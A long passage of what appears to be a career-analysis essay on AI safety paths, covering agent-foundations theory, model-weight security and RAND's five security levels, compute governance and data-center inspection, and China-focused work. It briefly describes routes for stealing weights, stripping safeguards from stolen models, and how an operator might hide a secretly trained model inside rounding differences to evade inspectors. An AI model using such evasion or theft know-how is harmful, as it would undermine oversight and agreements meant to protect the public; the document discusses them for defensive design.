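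This is a persuasive case for doing something besides experiments on current models, but it's less clear that theory solves the problem. DeepMind's researchers found Sparrow's fault by training the model and looking at what it wrote. Theorists have no superintelligent system to observe either, so a theorem about one is only as reliable as its assumptions. Irving himself proposes using both theory and experiments. Resolution, a new nonprofit where he is a co-founder and chief scientist, plans to combine mathematical models with scaled-down experiments designed to reproduce the problems that arise above human level. He doesn't expect a complete proof of safety. Showing that one family of training methods has a fundamental obstacle would be enough to give companies a reason to abandon those methods, or governments a reason to slow down.

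Irving considers theory dramatically underexplored because AI companies have so often succeeded by tinkering. If he's right, another good theorist adds more than another good experimenter on a crowded team. But he is arguing for theory about advanced systems in general, and agent foundations is only one kind. Resolution, which was hiring when the interview came out, is one of the few new employers for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who want to do this work.

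He also thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, since models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs. AI systems became very good at proving theorems in 2026, so this is much more plausible now than when MIRI wrote its agenda. Automation could shorten a 15-year program to three years if most of that time would have gone to proofs.

Problems in agent foundations often aren't stated precisely enough for a machine to prove an answer. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, Löb's theorem already shows what the program will do, but nobody has stated precisely what it should mean for an agent to consider an action it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant observe that once someone has divided the world into an agent and everything else, they have done "most of the work". If AI takes over the proofs, people may be left with formulating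 the problems, which is the slowest part. AI might soon do that too, but in the *TASTE* study a leading model was still worse than experienced researchers at judging safety proposals, and it didn't have to come up with the proposals itself.

80,000 Hours suggests that people who could have entered a top-ten PhD program in mathematics or theoretical computer science are likely to fit. It also lists four traits that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that has hired junior theorists, looked for: creativity; experience with proofs, algorithms or formalizing concepts; broad knowledge; and having thought a lot about alignment. Being able to turn a vague worry into a definition now distinguishes an applicant more than it did, and skill at proofs less, which changes which mathematicians should consider the field.

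80,000 Hours also describes a fairly quick test: spend 10 to 100 hours reading about one topic and about as long trying to come up with new ideas on it. The same review suggests that someone who enjoys the reading but has no ideas could lead empirical research first and move into theory later. Someone who has ideas should write them up, because with so few jobs and mentors, a good written idea may be the best way to get the attention of people who can judge it.

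## Information security

Information security has many employers, whereas agent foundations has very few. Almost every organization needs people to protect its computers and data, but few of those people work on catastrophic risks from AI. 80,000 Hours ranked the path fourth in 2025. It now calls the path AI security and recommends it mainly to people who already have security experience.

### What a thief would gain

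A leading model takes researchers, data and an expensive training run to build, but its abilities end up in one set of numbers, the model weights. A RAND report on securing these weights (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copied the weights could run the model with only its architecture, which the weights might reveal, and enough chips. The thief could then remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks or weapons design, and the developer could not monitor or stop this.

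Theft could also make developers hurry. Suppose a company is a year ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend six months testing a new model. If the rival steals the weights, the company loses its lead and falls behind with each month of testing. Fear of theft might have the same effect. In their 2019 essay on global catastrophic risks, *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser pointed out that a project's leaders will be more willing to invest in long safety checks if they are confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime.

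This kind of protection is temporary. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public, so if an equally capable open model appears after six months, even perfect security provides only six months of protection. That time can still be very valuable if people use it to repair software or prepare in other ways.

Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, distilled American models on an industrial scale, according to a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies concluded that this made the companies' development significantly faster and cheaper. Some of the pressure to race would therefore remain even if nobody stole any weights.

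A security team first works out who might attack, what they are capable of and what they would most want. It then installs the defenses it judges worthwhile and keeps checking that they work. For model weights, this means keeping few copies, limiting who can use them, recording every use, and paying skilled outsiders to attempt a break-in. Much of the job is persuasion, because security usually slows other people's work. Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote 80,000 Hours' earlier review of the path, thinks communication may be as important as technical knowledge. His opening example is the 2016 theft of emails from John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Podesta was suspicious of a message asking him to change his password, but a campaign aide, who later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", wrote back that it was "legitimate".

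### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They identified 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. These range from stolen passwords and out-of-date software to compromised suppliers, bribed employees and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. The study defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

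| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| 2 | Most professionals making an opportunistic, moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
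| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (a plausible claim at best) | Storage cut off from outside networks; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. As a hypothetical illustration, if a company had a 95% chance of withstanding each of the nine categories, and these chances were independent, it would have a 63% chance of withstanding all nine. Making one defense perfect would raise this only to 66%, whereas raising all nine to 99% would raise it to 91%. A brilliant specialist in one kind of attack may therefore add less than a competent person who notices weaknesses everyone else has missed.

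The levels are expert judgments, and the experts agreed much less about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Some also insisted that weights could not be safe unless the number of people authorized to use them fell to the low tens, but others called such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected it to require help from national security agencies.

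### Company security in 2026

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). That would leave them exposed to skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

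The objection is a good reason to doubt the exact level, but not the overall finding. In its risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no leading developer could stop them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security analysis of the same document, reports that the company's monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. This gap is also a weakness at level 3, which is supposed to stop insiders.

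A less serious incident that spring, in which nobody took any model weights, showed a similar gap. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including an early version of its powerful model Mythos, and used the models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company, which contained it within 90 minutes.

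Weights may be easier to protect than the ideas used to build better models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND extended the five levels to these ideas. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a stolen idea could save a rival a lot of compute. But ideas exist in documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can accidentally give one away at a conference. The main remedy is to let each person know only part of the whole. At the highest levels, this could mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which would slow their work and probably make it harder for outsiders to check what a company is doing.

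### How the path reached the main list

Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote their essay partly because their employer, Open Philanthropy, had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help its grantees and still had not found one. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures and run large teams elsewhere, while Open Philanthropy was offering an unusual job with little prestige in the profession. It also lacked the expertise to judge applicants and was cautious about giving a stranger access to sensitive information.

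They estimated that work on global catastrophic risks, mostly in AI, could use about 3 to 15 security experts at the time. They thought demand within ten years was more likely than not to exceed 25, and that demand for more than 75 was at least plausible. Todd later described a rule that a path should have room for 30 or more people, which security would not have met in 2019. The forecast now looks low. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the speaker reported that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen, and that the company planned to double it soon. Some of them may not count as focused on catastrophic risk, but one company alone came close to the ten-year figure before the ten years were up.

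80,000 Hours largely relied on this essay in its 2020 list of promising ideas outside the priority paths. It also noted disagreement from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had argued on its podcast that security would become increasingly crucial in general but doubted that it was especially important for AI or biological risks.

Bloomfield's review suggested spending the first few years somewhere with good security and experienced colleagues, such as a technology company or a bank, and only then moving to an organization that does important work. People could start with a computing degree or a junior IT support job. He also warned about "security theatre", in which an organization meets formal standards without becoming much safer. When 80,000 Hours promoted the path in April 2023, it gave three main reasons: AI companies found the jobs hard to fill, people who wanted to do good underrated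 the field, and the skills would be valuable even if someone never found a high-impact job.

### Whether the reasons for promotion hold up

Hiring was difficult, but there were several possible causes. One reader of Zabel and Muehlhauser's essay had hired security consultants and found it no harder than other hiring. One of the two replied that they had in mind jobs closer to that of a security officer, who would have to plan for unfamiliar threats such as attacks by states. If the problem was mostly pay, a rich AI company could solve it by offering more, and an altruistic applicant would only replace the next-best candidate.

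The case for altruistic recruits therefore depends on their doing the work differently. A reader of Bloomfield's review asked why organizations couldn't just explain their needs to ordinary professionals. A reply described a company with altruistic goals that had tried. Its contractors wrote policies warning staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale, although sales had nothing to do with why it wanted better security. Many security professionals also choose not to defend against states, because few clients would pay for it. This evidence is anecdotal, but most clients do want something different from what the world needs from an AI company.

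Neglect is harder to judge because the field has changed so much since 2023. AI and cybersecurity is no longer an overlooked subject. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others signed an open letter calling for action on AI-enabled attacks, as Sabin reported in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (2026). The most neglected part is probably defense against states, which Anthropic says is beyond its current safeguards. 80,000 Hours focuses on work that addresses catastrophic risks, though it also considers conventional security jobs that use AI tools useful.

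The argument about market value was sound for the person taking the risk. In 2021 the median American information security analyst earned more than $100,000 a year, and the government expected jobs in the field to grow by 35% over the following decade. But a good fallback is weak evidence of how much a path helps the world, so it should affect a path's rank only if it leads to donations or persuades good people to try the path. The 35% forecast also predates AI systems that can do part of an analyst's job.

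### What the 2026 review means for a student

Bloomfield described routes for people starting from nothing. 80,000 Hours' 2026 review, *AI security*, is mainly for professionals and says they can start applying for jobs right away. It also covers a wider range of work, including containing misaligned AI systems and checking that countries comply with AI agreements.

80,000 Hours gives two main reasons for putting security experience first. Most of what a specialist needs to know about AI is conceptual and easy to learn alone or on the job, while learning to think like an attacker takes years of practice. Leaders in AI safety also tend to know a lot about AI and little about security, so they need colleagues who know security. The staff offer no data on how long either kind of training takes, but the claim is plausible. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* also names a lack of experienced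 people as the main obstacle to work on the problems it lists.

When the review appeared in June 2026, 80,000 Hours rated the path "recommended". By October it had changed the rating to "recommended for those with security experience". The advice on fit hardly changed, so the staff were probably correcting a misleading label rather than responding to new evidence. The new rating is more useful to most readers than the old fourth-place ranking, which assumed equal fit, because it makes clear that the recommendation depends on their background.

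A student has less time to benefit. The table shows the chance that each of three people will be ready before powerful AI arrives, assuming, as in the earlier comparison of research projects, that it has the same chance of arriving every year. The preparation times are invented.

| Preparation | Median arrival in nine years | Median arrival in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced professional who needs three months | 98% | 94% |
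| Student who masters one subfield in 18 months | 89% | 71% |
| Student who takes a four-year degree and works in industry for three years | 58% | 20% |

The review, in line with the middle row, advises beginners to quickly become expert in one narrow area, join a research fellowship such as the one MATS runs, or work with a leading academic group. This is faster than Bloomfield's route but gives up some of the breadth he recommended, and someone with narrow expertise has fewer other options if employers lose interest in that area.

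Beginners also need someone to learn from. 80,000 Hours says the field has far more junior than senior people, and that many small AI safety organizations have few staff with practical security experience. A new graduate at one of them might be the only security person there, with nobody to point out mistakes, so Bloomfield's advice to start where security is already good still seems right for most students. They can test whether the work suits them through free online exercises and "capture the flag" contests, in which teams break into practice systems. A student who is already good at machine learning probably shouldn't switch just because security employers are short of staff, since the shortage is of senior people.

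### Mythos and the demand for specialists

Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI*, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, one of them 27 years old, and 99% were still open to attack when the company announced this. Anthropic first gave the model to a small group of partners to repair important software. In their first month with it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs than in the previous year.

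Some researchers told Fortune (2026) that smaller, cheaper open models may already be able to do much of what Mythos can. If so, guarding Mythos achieves less than Anthropic hoped, and everyone else needs defenders sooner.

Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* points out that the same improvements help both attackers and defenders. They also increase the number of flaws people must deal with while reducing the work each one takes. Suppose a security team handles 20 flaws a month at four hours each, or 80 hours in total. If an AI system then finds 400 a month and cuts the time for each to half an hour, the team has 200 hours of work. Once the team has fixed the old flaws, it might again see only 20 a month, which would take ten hours.

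These figures are invented, and the workload may never fall that far, because companies keep writing new software. Security professionals told Tucker, for *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026), that they expected to find and patch holes forever. Attackers are also becoming more productive. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes AI's skill at writing exploits as less dangerous than its help throughout an attack, which lets people with fewer resources hit more targets faster. In the same month, participants in a bug-hunting program used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT, as Rao reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026).

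For the next few years, Mythos and similar systems will probably raise demand for experienced specialists, because someone has to decide which of thousands of flaws matter, check that repairs don't break anything, and redesign systems that can't be repaired. Even flawless code wouldn't protect a company from bribed employees or physical break-ins. Beginners who mainly find routine bugs have poorer prospects, much like the junior programmers that employers described to MATS. A student who starts a long training course now may finish after the surge in repairs has passed.

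### Helping the developer as well as the public

Someone who protects a company's models also protects its profits and its lead over competitors. Bloomfield responds that preventing attacks generally makes the world safer, even when it isn't clear that the victim does good, because so much of the harm from a hack falls on other people. This argument is convincing for customers' personal data, and for model weights if the likely thief is a criminal group or a hostile state. For weights, it is less convincing to a reader who considers the developer as dangerous as the thief.

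Better security can also remove a reason to slow down. Several companies' policies require stronger protection for more capable models, so a good security team might let its employer move ahead sooner. Weak security has not held Anthropic back much. It kept offering models more capable than Claude Opus 4 while admitting that its protection for models at that level fell short. If companies will build these systems anyway, a specialist who turns down the job does little to slow them and may leave the weights easier to steal.

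The objection is strongest for people who worry most about a small group using AI to seize power, since good security does not stop the people who control the system. Security experts with that worry can use the same skills outside the AI developers, at CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute or a think tank. Government may need those skills especially badly. Eight weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released a public version called Fable, and within days US officials forced the company to disable it on national security grounds. 80,000 Hours called the government's response "haphazard" and cited it as a reason for more security experts to apply for government jobs.

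## Compute and hardware expertise

80,000 Hours ranked AI hardware fifth in 2025, largely because of work on compute governance. Under this approach, governments would track the most powerful chips, decide who may buy them and check what they are used for. It tries to take advantage of the fact that chips, unlike a model's weights, can't be copied over a network.

### Why regulators look at chips

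A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to train a model. People can copy data and algorithms in minutes, but a company has to buy or rent every chip. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and their coauthors argued for regulating compute in a 2024 paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that a large cluster is easy to detect because it uses thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and that sellers can refuse to supply a customer. Regulators can also measure computing, for example by multiplying chips by hours. Few firms make advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, which cost $150 million each, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*.

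Sastry and coauthors also warned that these controls could expose private information, hold back useful research and concentrate power in whoever allocates the chips. They thought the rules should exempt small-scale computing. That exemption could miss a dangerous model with a narrow purpose, for instance in biology, because it might need little compute.

Heim, then at GovAI, gave a more practical account in Wiblin and Harris's *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (June 2023), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He guessed that fewer than 100 organizations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. He wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. Cloud companies could help enforce rules because they can cut off a customer at any moment, while a chip that has left the country is much harder to control. These companies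 promise not to look at what customers do, which is why Netflix is willing to rent from Amazon, a direct competitor. They would therefore know only how many chips a customer used and for how long, but Heim thought even this would help a lot.

Heim didn't expect compute controls to work forever. Wiblin worried that training would become so efficient that a home computer could eventually do what had once taken a supercomputer, perhaps within a decade or two. Heim answered that controls buy time, and that large companies and governments would probably still have better models to defend themselves with.

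### The export controls

By then the US government was already restricting chip exports to China. Its October 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's substitute for the Chinese market kept the performance of its A100 chip but cut the data rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, officials dropped the limit on data rate and set new limits on total performance and performance per unit of chip area, which were harder to design around.

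Later changes had more to do with politics. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended licensing to much of the world and set requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration abandoned it in May. It later licensed some chips for sale to China, but they were still not shipping in September 2026, as Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). China's government has also rationed purchases of Nvidia chips, according to 80,000 Hours.

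Hardware specialists can advise on where to set a limit, but the answer depends on what the limit is for. Helen Toner of CSET told Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of export controls. If the goal was to keep Chinese models years behind, the controls have failed, since 80,000 Hours put the gap at only six months in 2026. Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them abroad and copy American models. If the goal was to limit China's total computing capacity, the controls may have done better. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes a November 2026 estimate that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Export controls are only one possible reason for that difference.

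### How hardware joined the list

80,000 Hours was interested in hardware before the controls. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Koehler and a researcher at OpenAI discussed hardware expertise as a way to do good. Grunewald's full review followed in 2023, and the path was on the main list by December of that year.

The review argued that compute is a key input to AI progress, that policymakers were becoming more receptive as public awareness of AI risk grew, and that very few people motivated by existential risk knew the subject. Grunewald estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 3 to 12 such people worked full-time on forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and 10 to 20 on other compute governance projects. He based these numbers on asking around and counting the people he knew of. The export controls probably contributed to the recommendation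 too, because they had shown that a government would regulate chips and could get the details wrong, but Grunewald did not cite them as a reason.

### The jobs

Research is the most common kind of job. A policy analyst at a think tank such as CSET, RAND or the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) interviews engineers, writes briefs for officials and tries to predict how a chip designer would respond to a new limit. Supply-chain researchers work out who makes and owns the chips. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips used in AI data centers in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments rose 65% from the previous quarter, but the computing power they supplied doubled because the newer chips were more powerful, so a regulator who only counted chips would have missed about a third of the growth.

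Chip engineers can design security features, such as a way for a chip to prove what software it is running. Heim warned in 2023 that policymakers expect too much of such features. The iPhone's security took years of work, and he thought someone could probably still buy a way past it for $100 million. He preferred adapting existing mechanisms to inventing new ones. Other engineers build the systems that inspectors would need. In August 2026 the *Opportunities Board* listed a job at Lucid Computing in San Francisco for a hardware engineer to design "secure, verifiable compute pipelines".

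80,000 Hours recommends the hardware path most strongly to people who already have expertise in it. They can apply for policy fellowships, and some can go straight into senior research or policy jobs. A recent graduate would do better to work first at a company such as Nvidia. The staff think it's unclear whether hardware is the best subject to learn for someone with no background, since the most useful knowledge takes years of study or work.

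### Checking that a data center isn't training

Two governments might agree to stop training new models but let their data centers keep serving customers with existing ones. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, keeps chips busy just as training does, so a monthly electricity bill can't be used to tell the two apart. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British company that builds prototype tools for doing so. In the pilot he described to 80,000 Hours, a separate server reruns the cluster's inference, and the verifier checks that the agreed model explains all of the network traffic.

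Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to record that traffic without revealing it. An inspection that combined the two ideas might go like this:

1. The operator declares which models it runs and deposits a hash of each one's weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
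2. Inspectors attach taps to every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The taps hash and time-stamp whatever passes, so the operator can't alter the record later.
3. Inspectors choose some of the records at random. The operator sends the original prompts and answers to a sealed server, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The sealed server runs the same prompts through the declared model. The operator also has to supply the random numbers that the model used to choose its words. The answers should then agree, apart from tiny differences in how chips round numbers.
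5. Inspectors investigate any traffic that the declared model cannot explain.

Random checks are effective against an operator who secretly trains a new model and tries to send it out. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is one terabyte, the cluster sends out ten terabytes a day, and inspectors check 300 equal-sized batches of that traffic each day. If the operator uses 1% of the traffic for the secret model, the transfer takes ten days, and inspectors can expect about 30 of their 3,000 checks to find part of the model. If the operator uses only 0.01%, the transfer takes 1,000 days, but the expected number of hits is still 30.

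An operator might instead hide the model inside answers that look correct, using the rounding differences that the fourth step has to tolerate. Engineers therefore need to keep that tolerance very small.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the same paper, concludes that matching traffic would satisfy an inspector that the cluster is doing no undeclared work, which seems slightly too strong. Matching traffic would show that no undeclared results left through the cables, but a company could still train a model inside and keep it there until the agreement collapsed or someone carried it out on a disk. Guards, locks and some way of accounting for the chips' time therefore matter too.

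Much of this equipment isn't ready. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes Amodo's grades for the field's progress. The algorithms have advanced significantly, but securing the server, making sure that taps are properly installed, and physical security are all "not on track". Nobody had started trying to break the rerunning method, which is the test a suspicious government would care about most. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it was running a prototype on its own commercial service to check that answers come from a particular set of weights.

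Milton estimates that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on compute verification. He contrasts this with the billions of dollars the United States spent on Project Vela, which detected nuclear tests during the Cold War. His company would benefit from more spending, but even if he has missed half the engineers, the field is tiny. Both sides of an agreement would have to test and trust custom hardware before relying on it, so Milton expects a hurried agreement to use existing tools. People who join the field after governments sign a deal may be too late to improve its first version.

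### Thresholds that miss capable models

Better algorithms weaken any rule that uses compute as a measure of danger. In an older projection, CNAS estimated that better algorithms and cheaper hardware would together cut the cost of training a model of a given ability by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, for example from $100 million to $100,000.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that starts at 10²⁶, such as the one in the abandoned Diffusion Framework, would miss them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the same conclusion, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He added that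 relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

Lower compute requirements also make inspection harder. The chip from the earlier example of drafting a reporting rule can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and is busy 40% of the time. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 of these chips, but reaching 10²⁵ takes only about 3,200. Inspectors have to look for much smaller sites, and Heim's registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips would miss some of them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argued that Kaplan's figure was "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements, because they assume that inspectors can watch every cluster big enough to be dangerous. One reply pointed out that Kaplan's claim covers only most models, so the strongest, such as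 Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

A lower threshold also has a drawback, because it covers more models every year. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. A regulator with a small staff could not examine all of them closely, and many would be far behind the frontier by then.

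*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would trigger a notice to the regulator and further tests, and the results would determine what the company must do. Regulators would also update the threshold and add other measures. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, since nobody would test it.

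In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all of its chip hours and publish how it divided them between research on new abilities, serving customers and other work. This would replace reliance on the size of single training runs. In their example, research falls from 66% of compute to 20% when a company slows down. They concede that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. The rule would still cover a company that found a more efficient training method, but that company could achieve more with its 20%.

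McCandlish also stressed that compute remains an important foundation of AI research and development, 凤凰网 reported. Kaplan's figure is a strong argument against a rule that depends on one threshold. It is a weaker argument against hardware careers, because someone has to design a replacement rule and keep revising it. The figure also makes this work more urgent, since inspectors would have more places to watch with each gain in efficiency.

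### Whether hardware specialists speed AI up

Someone who joins Nvidia to learn about chips will also help the company make better ones. 80,000 Hours accepts that this could accelerate AI and values such jobs mainly for the skills and connections they provide. The usual defense of taking these jobs is that one engineer among tens of thousands makes little difference to a chip company, while one more person in a field of 50 adds 2% to its workforce. This argument holds only if the engineer eventually leaves for that field. Policy and research jobs pay much less, so 80,000 Hours suggests that people in industry save more than usual, or donate everything they earn above a set amount, to avoid coming to depend on the salary.

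The reply also depends on there being enough time. Someone who starts a four-year degree in computer engineering in 2027 and then spends three years in industry would begin governance work in 2034. An experienced chip or network engineer could begin in 2027 without first contributing more to the industry's progress.

Governance work can also do harm. Restricting chips could raise tensions between countries or help a few companies and governments concentrate power, and a government could misuse a system built to monitor chips. An engineer who thinks these dangers outweigh the benefits has good reason to choose another path, or work on the designs that reveal the least about what people are computing.

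### A tiny field without a bottleneck label

80,000 Hours did not mark hardware as a "key bottleneck" in June 2026, although the path has fewer workers than most on its list. It gave no reason, but its review says the staff find it hard to estimate how many more hardware experts the field needs, which may be why. Researchers told them that there was a strong need for expertise, but not whether that meant many more people or only a few. In some areas of AI hardware, nobody working on existential risk is an expert, but a single person might fill each of those gaps, so even a serious shortage wouldn't create openings for hundreds of readers.

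80,000 Hours may also have marked the same work as a bottleneck under another name. It did mark technical governance as a bottleneck, and it counts finding ways to verify how a data center uses its chips as part of that field. Milton's 50 engineers would fit under either technical governance or hardware expertise.

Hardware's ranking may also reflect old evidence. The review that 80,000 Hours had online in July 2026 was nearly identical to Grunewald's earlier text and still used headcounts from mid-2023, before most of the work on verification. A new investigation might give hardware a higher priority, at least for engineers. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya asks urgently for people with backgrounds in networking, hardware, security or starting companies. But he is recruiting for his own project, as Jones was for Anthropic in 2021, and the field still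 has few employers who could take on many applicants. Milton asks for money and equipment as well as people. For now, an engineer with ten years' experience of data-center networks has a much better case for applying than a student attracted by reports that the field is small.

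## Careers focused on China

Engineers are developing inspection tools for data centers mostly with a possible agreement between the United States and China in mind. Someone also has to work out what the two governments might agree to. 80,000 Hours has recommended careers focused on China since February 2018, six months before it published its first list of priority paths. The path at first covered China's part in almost every global problem the staff cared about, and they narrowed it to AI in 2022.

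### The 2018 guide

Todd wrote 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* with Brian Tse. Tse now runs Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Todd and Tse argued that the largest global problems would be difficult to solve without better coordination between Western and Chinese groups. China is a major nuclear power and has almost a fifth of the world's people. They thought it was probably the third most important country for advanced AI, after the United States and the United Kingdom, which they included only because DeepMind is based in London. Few people in the West knew much about China. American colleges had three times as many students of French as of Chinese, and Todd had studied history at school for 13 years without taking a module on the country.

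Many effective altruist organizations wanted advice on China but struggled to find anyone who knew both the country and the organizations' priorities. Todd and Tse thought it would be useful for 10 to 20 people in the movement to develop this expertise within a few years. They defined expertise as at least three years spent studying the relevant topics or living in China. They chose ten as a minimum so that several people could cover each major area, though their example includes only nine (four on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one on something else). They wanted 30 or more people to try the path seriously, so they seem to have expected most to give up or fall short.

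The advisers recommended careers focused on China to people with an interest in the country and a talent for the humanities, and suggested that those with strong quantitative skills work directly on AI or pandemics instead. A native English speaker would need 6 to 18 months of full-time study to hold a conversation in Chinese, and at least several years to write it well enough for business.

Todd and Tse also warned readers against trying to spread effective altruism in China, and preferred to build a few strong connections with Chinese experts. A bad first message is hard to withdraw. Years after 80,000 Hours changed its advice, many people in Britain and America still thought it was mainly about earning to give. In China the government is wary of private groups that promote change from below, and an organization that ends up on a blacklist may never recover. Translation had already caused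 problems. The first Chinese name for effective altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice and sounded foreign. One translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by only one character from 生化危机, the title of a computer game.

This advice seems good for a movement that has a foreign name and wants to recruit. It applies less well to AI safety, which Chinese scientists and officials now discuss among themselves.

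### What "sometimes recommended" means

When 80,000 Hours created the narrower AI path in 2022, *Which career paths are highest-impact?* explained that China had little AI safety research and a good chance of producing the most powerful AI systems of the next 50 years. The second reason depends on a long horizon. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, American companies will probably build it first, and the path matters mainly because of what the American and Chinese governments might agree to and what Chinese companies do soon afterwards.

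In September 2025 the AI path ranked sixth of 11, while 80,000 Hours kept the broader China path on its second, unranked list. By April 2026 *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, 80,000 Hours' review of the AI path, rated it "sometimes recommended". The staff explained that the career would be the best option for some people with an especially good personal fit. The rating was the same in September 2026. It's unclear when the staff first used it, and the review may already have included it when the path ranked sixth.

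80,000 Hours still listed the AI path among its AI-focused careers in June 2026, so the "sometimes recommended" rating doesn't necessarily mean a demotion, even though the second tier had the same name in 2022. The 2018 guide to the broader path has the higher rating, "recommended", although the staff had placed that path in the lower tier. 80,000 Hours describes its investigation of the broader path as medium-depth and that of the AI path as shallow, which may explain the difference. Or the staff may mean that few of their readers have the languages and background the AI path requires.

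### The argument for the path

The September 2026 version of 80,000 Hours' review *China-related AI safety and governance* argues that each country will tend to do too little to make AI safer, because a country that slows down bears the whole burden while the rest of the world shares the benefit. Countries have overcome this kind of problem before, for example to protect the ozone layer, but 80,000 Hours expects AI to be harder because being first could bring such large advantages.

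The advisers also doubt that China and the United States will start to cooperate without deliberate effort. According to one theory of international relations, conflict becomes more likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as powerful as the dominant country. Scholars disagree about whether the theory is correct and whether it applies to this case. The two governments also disagree about values and about legitimate uses of technology.

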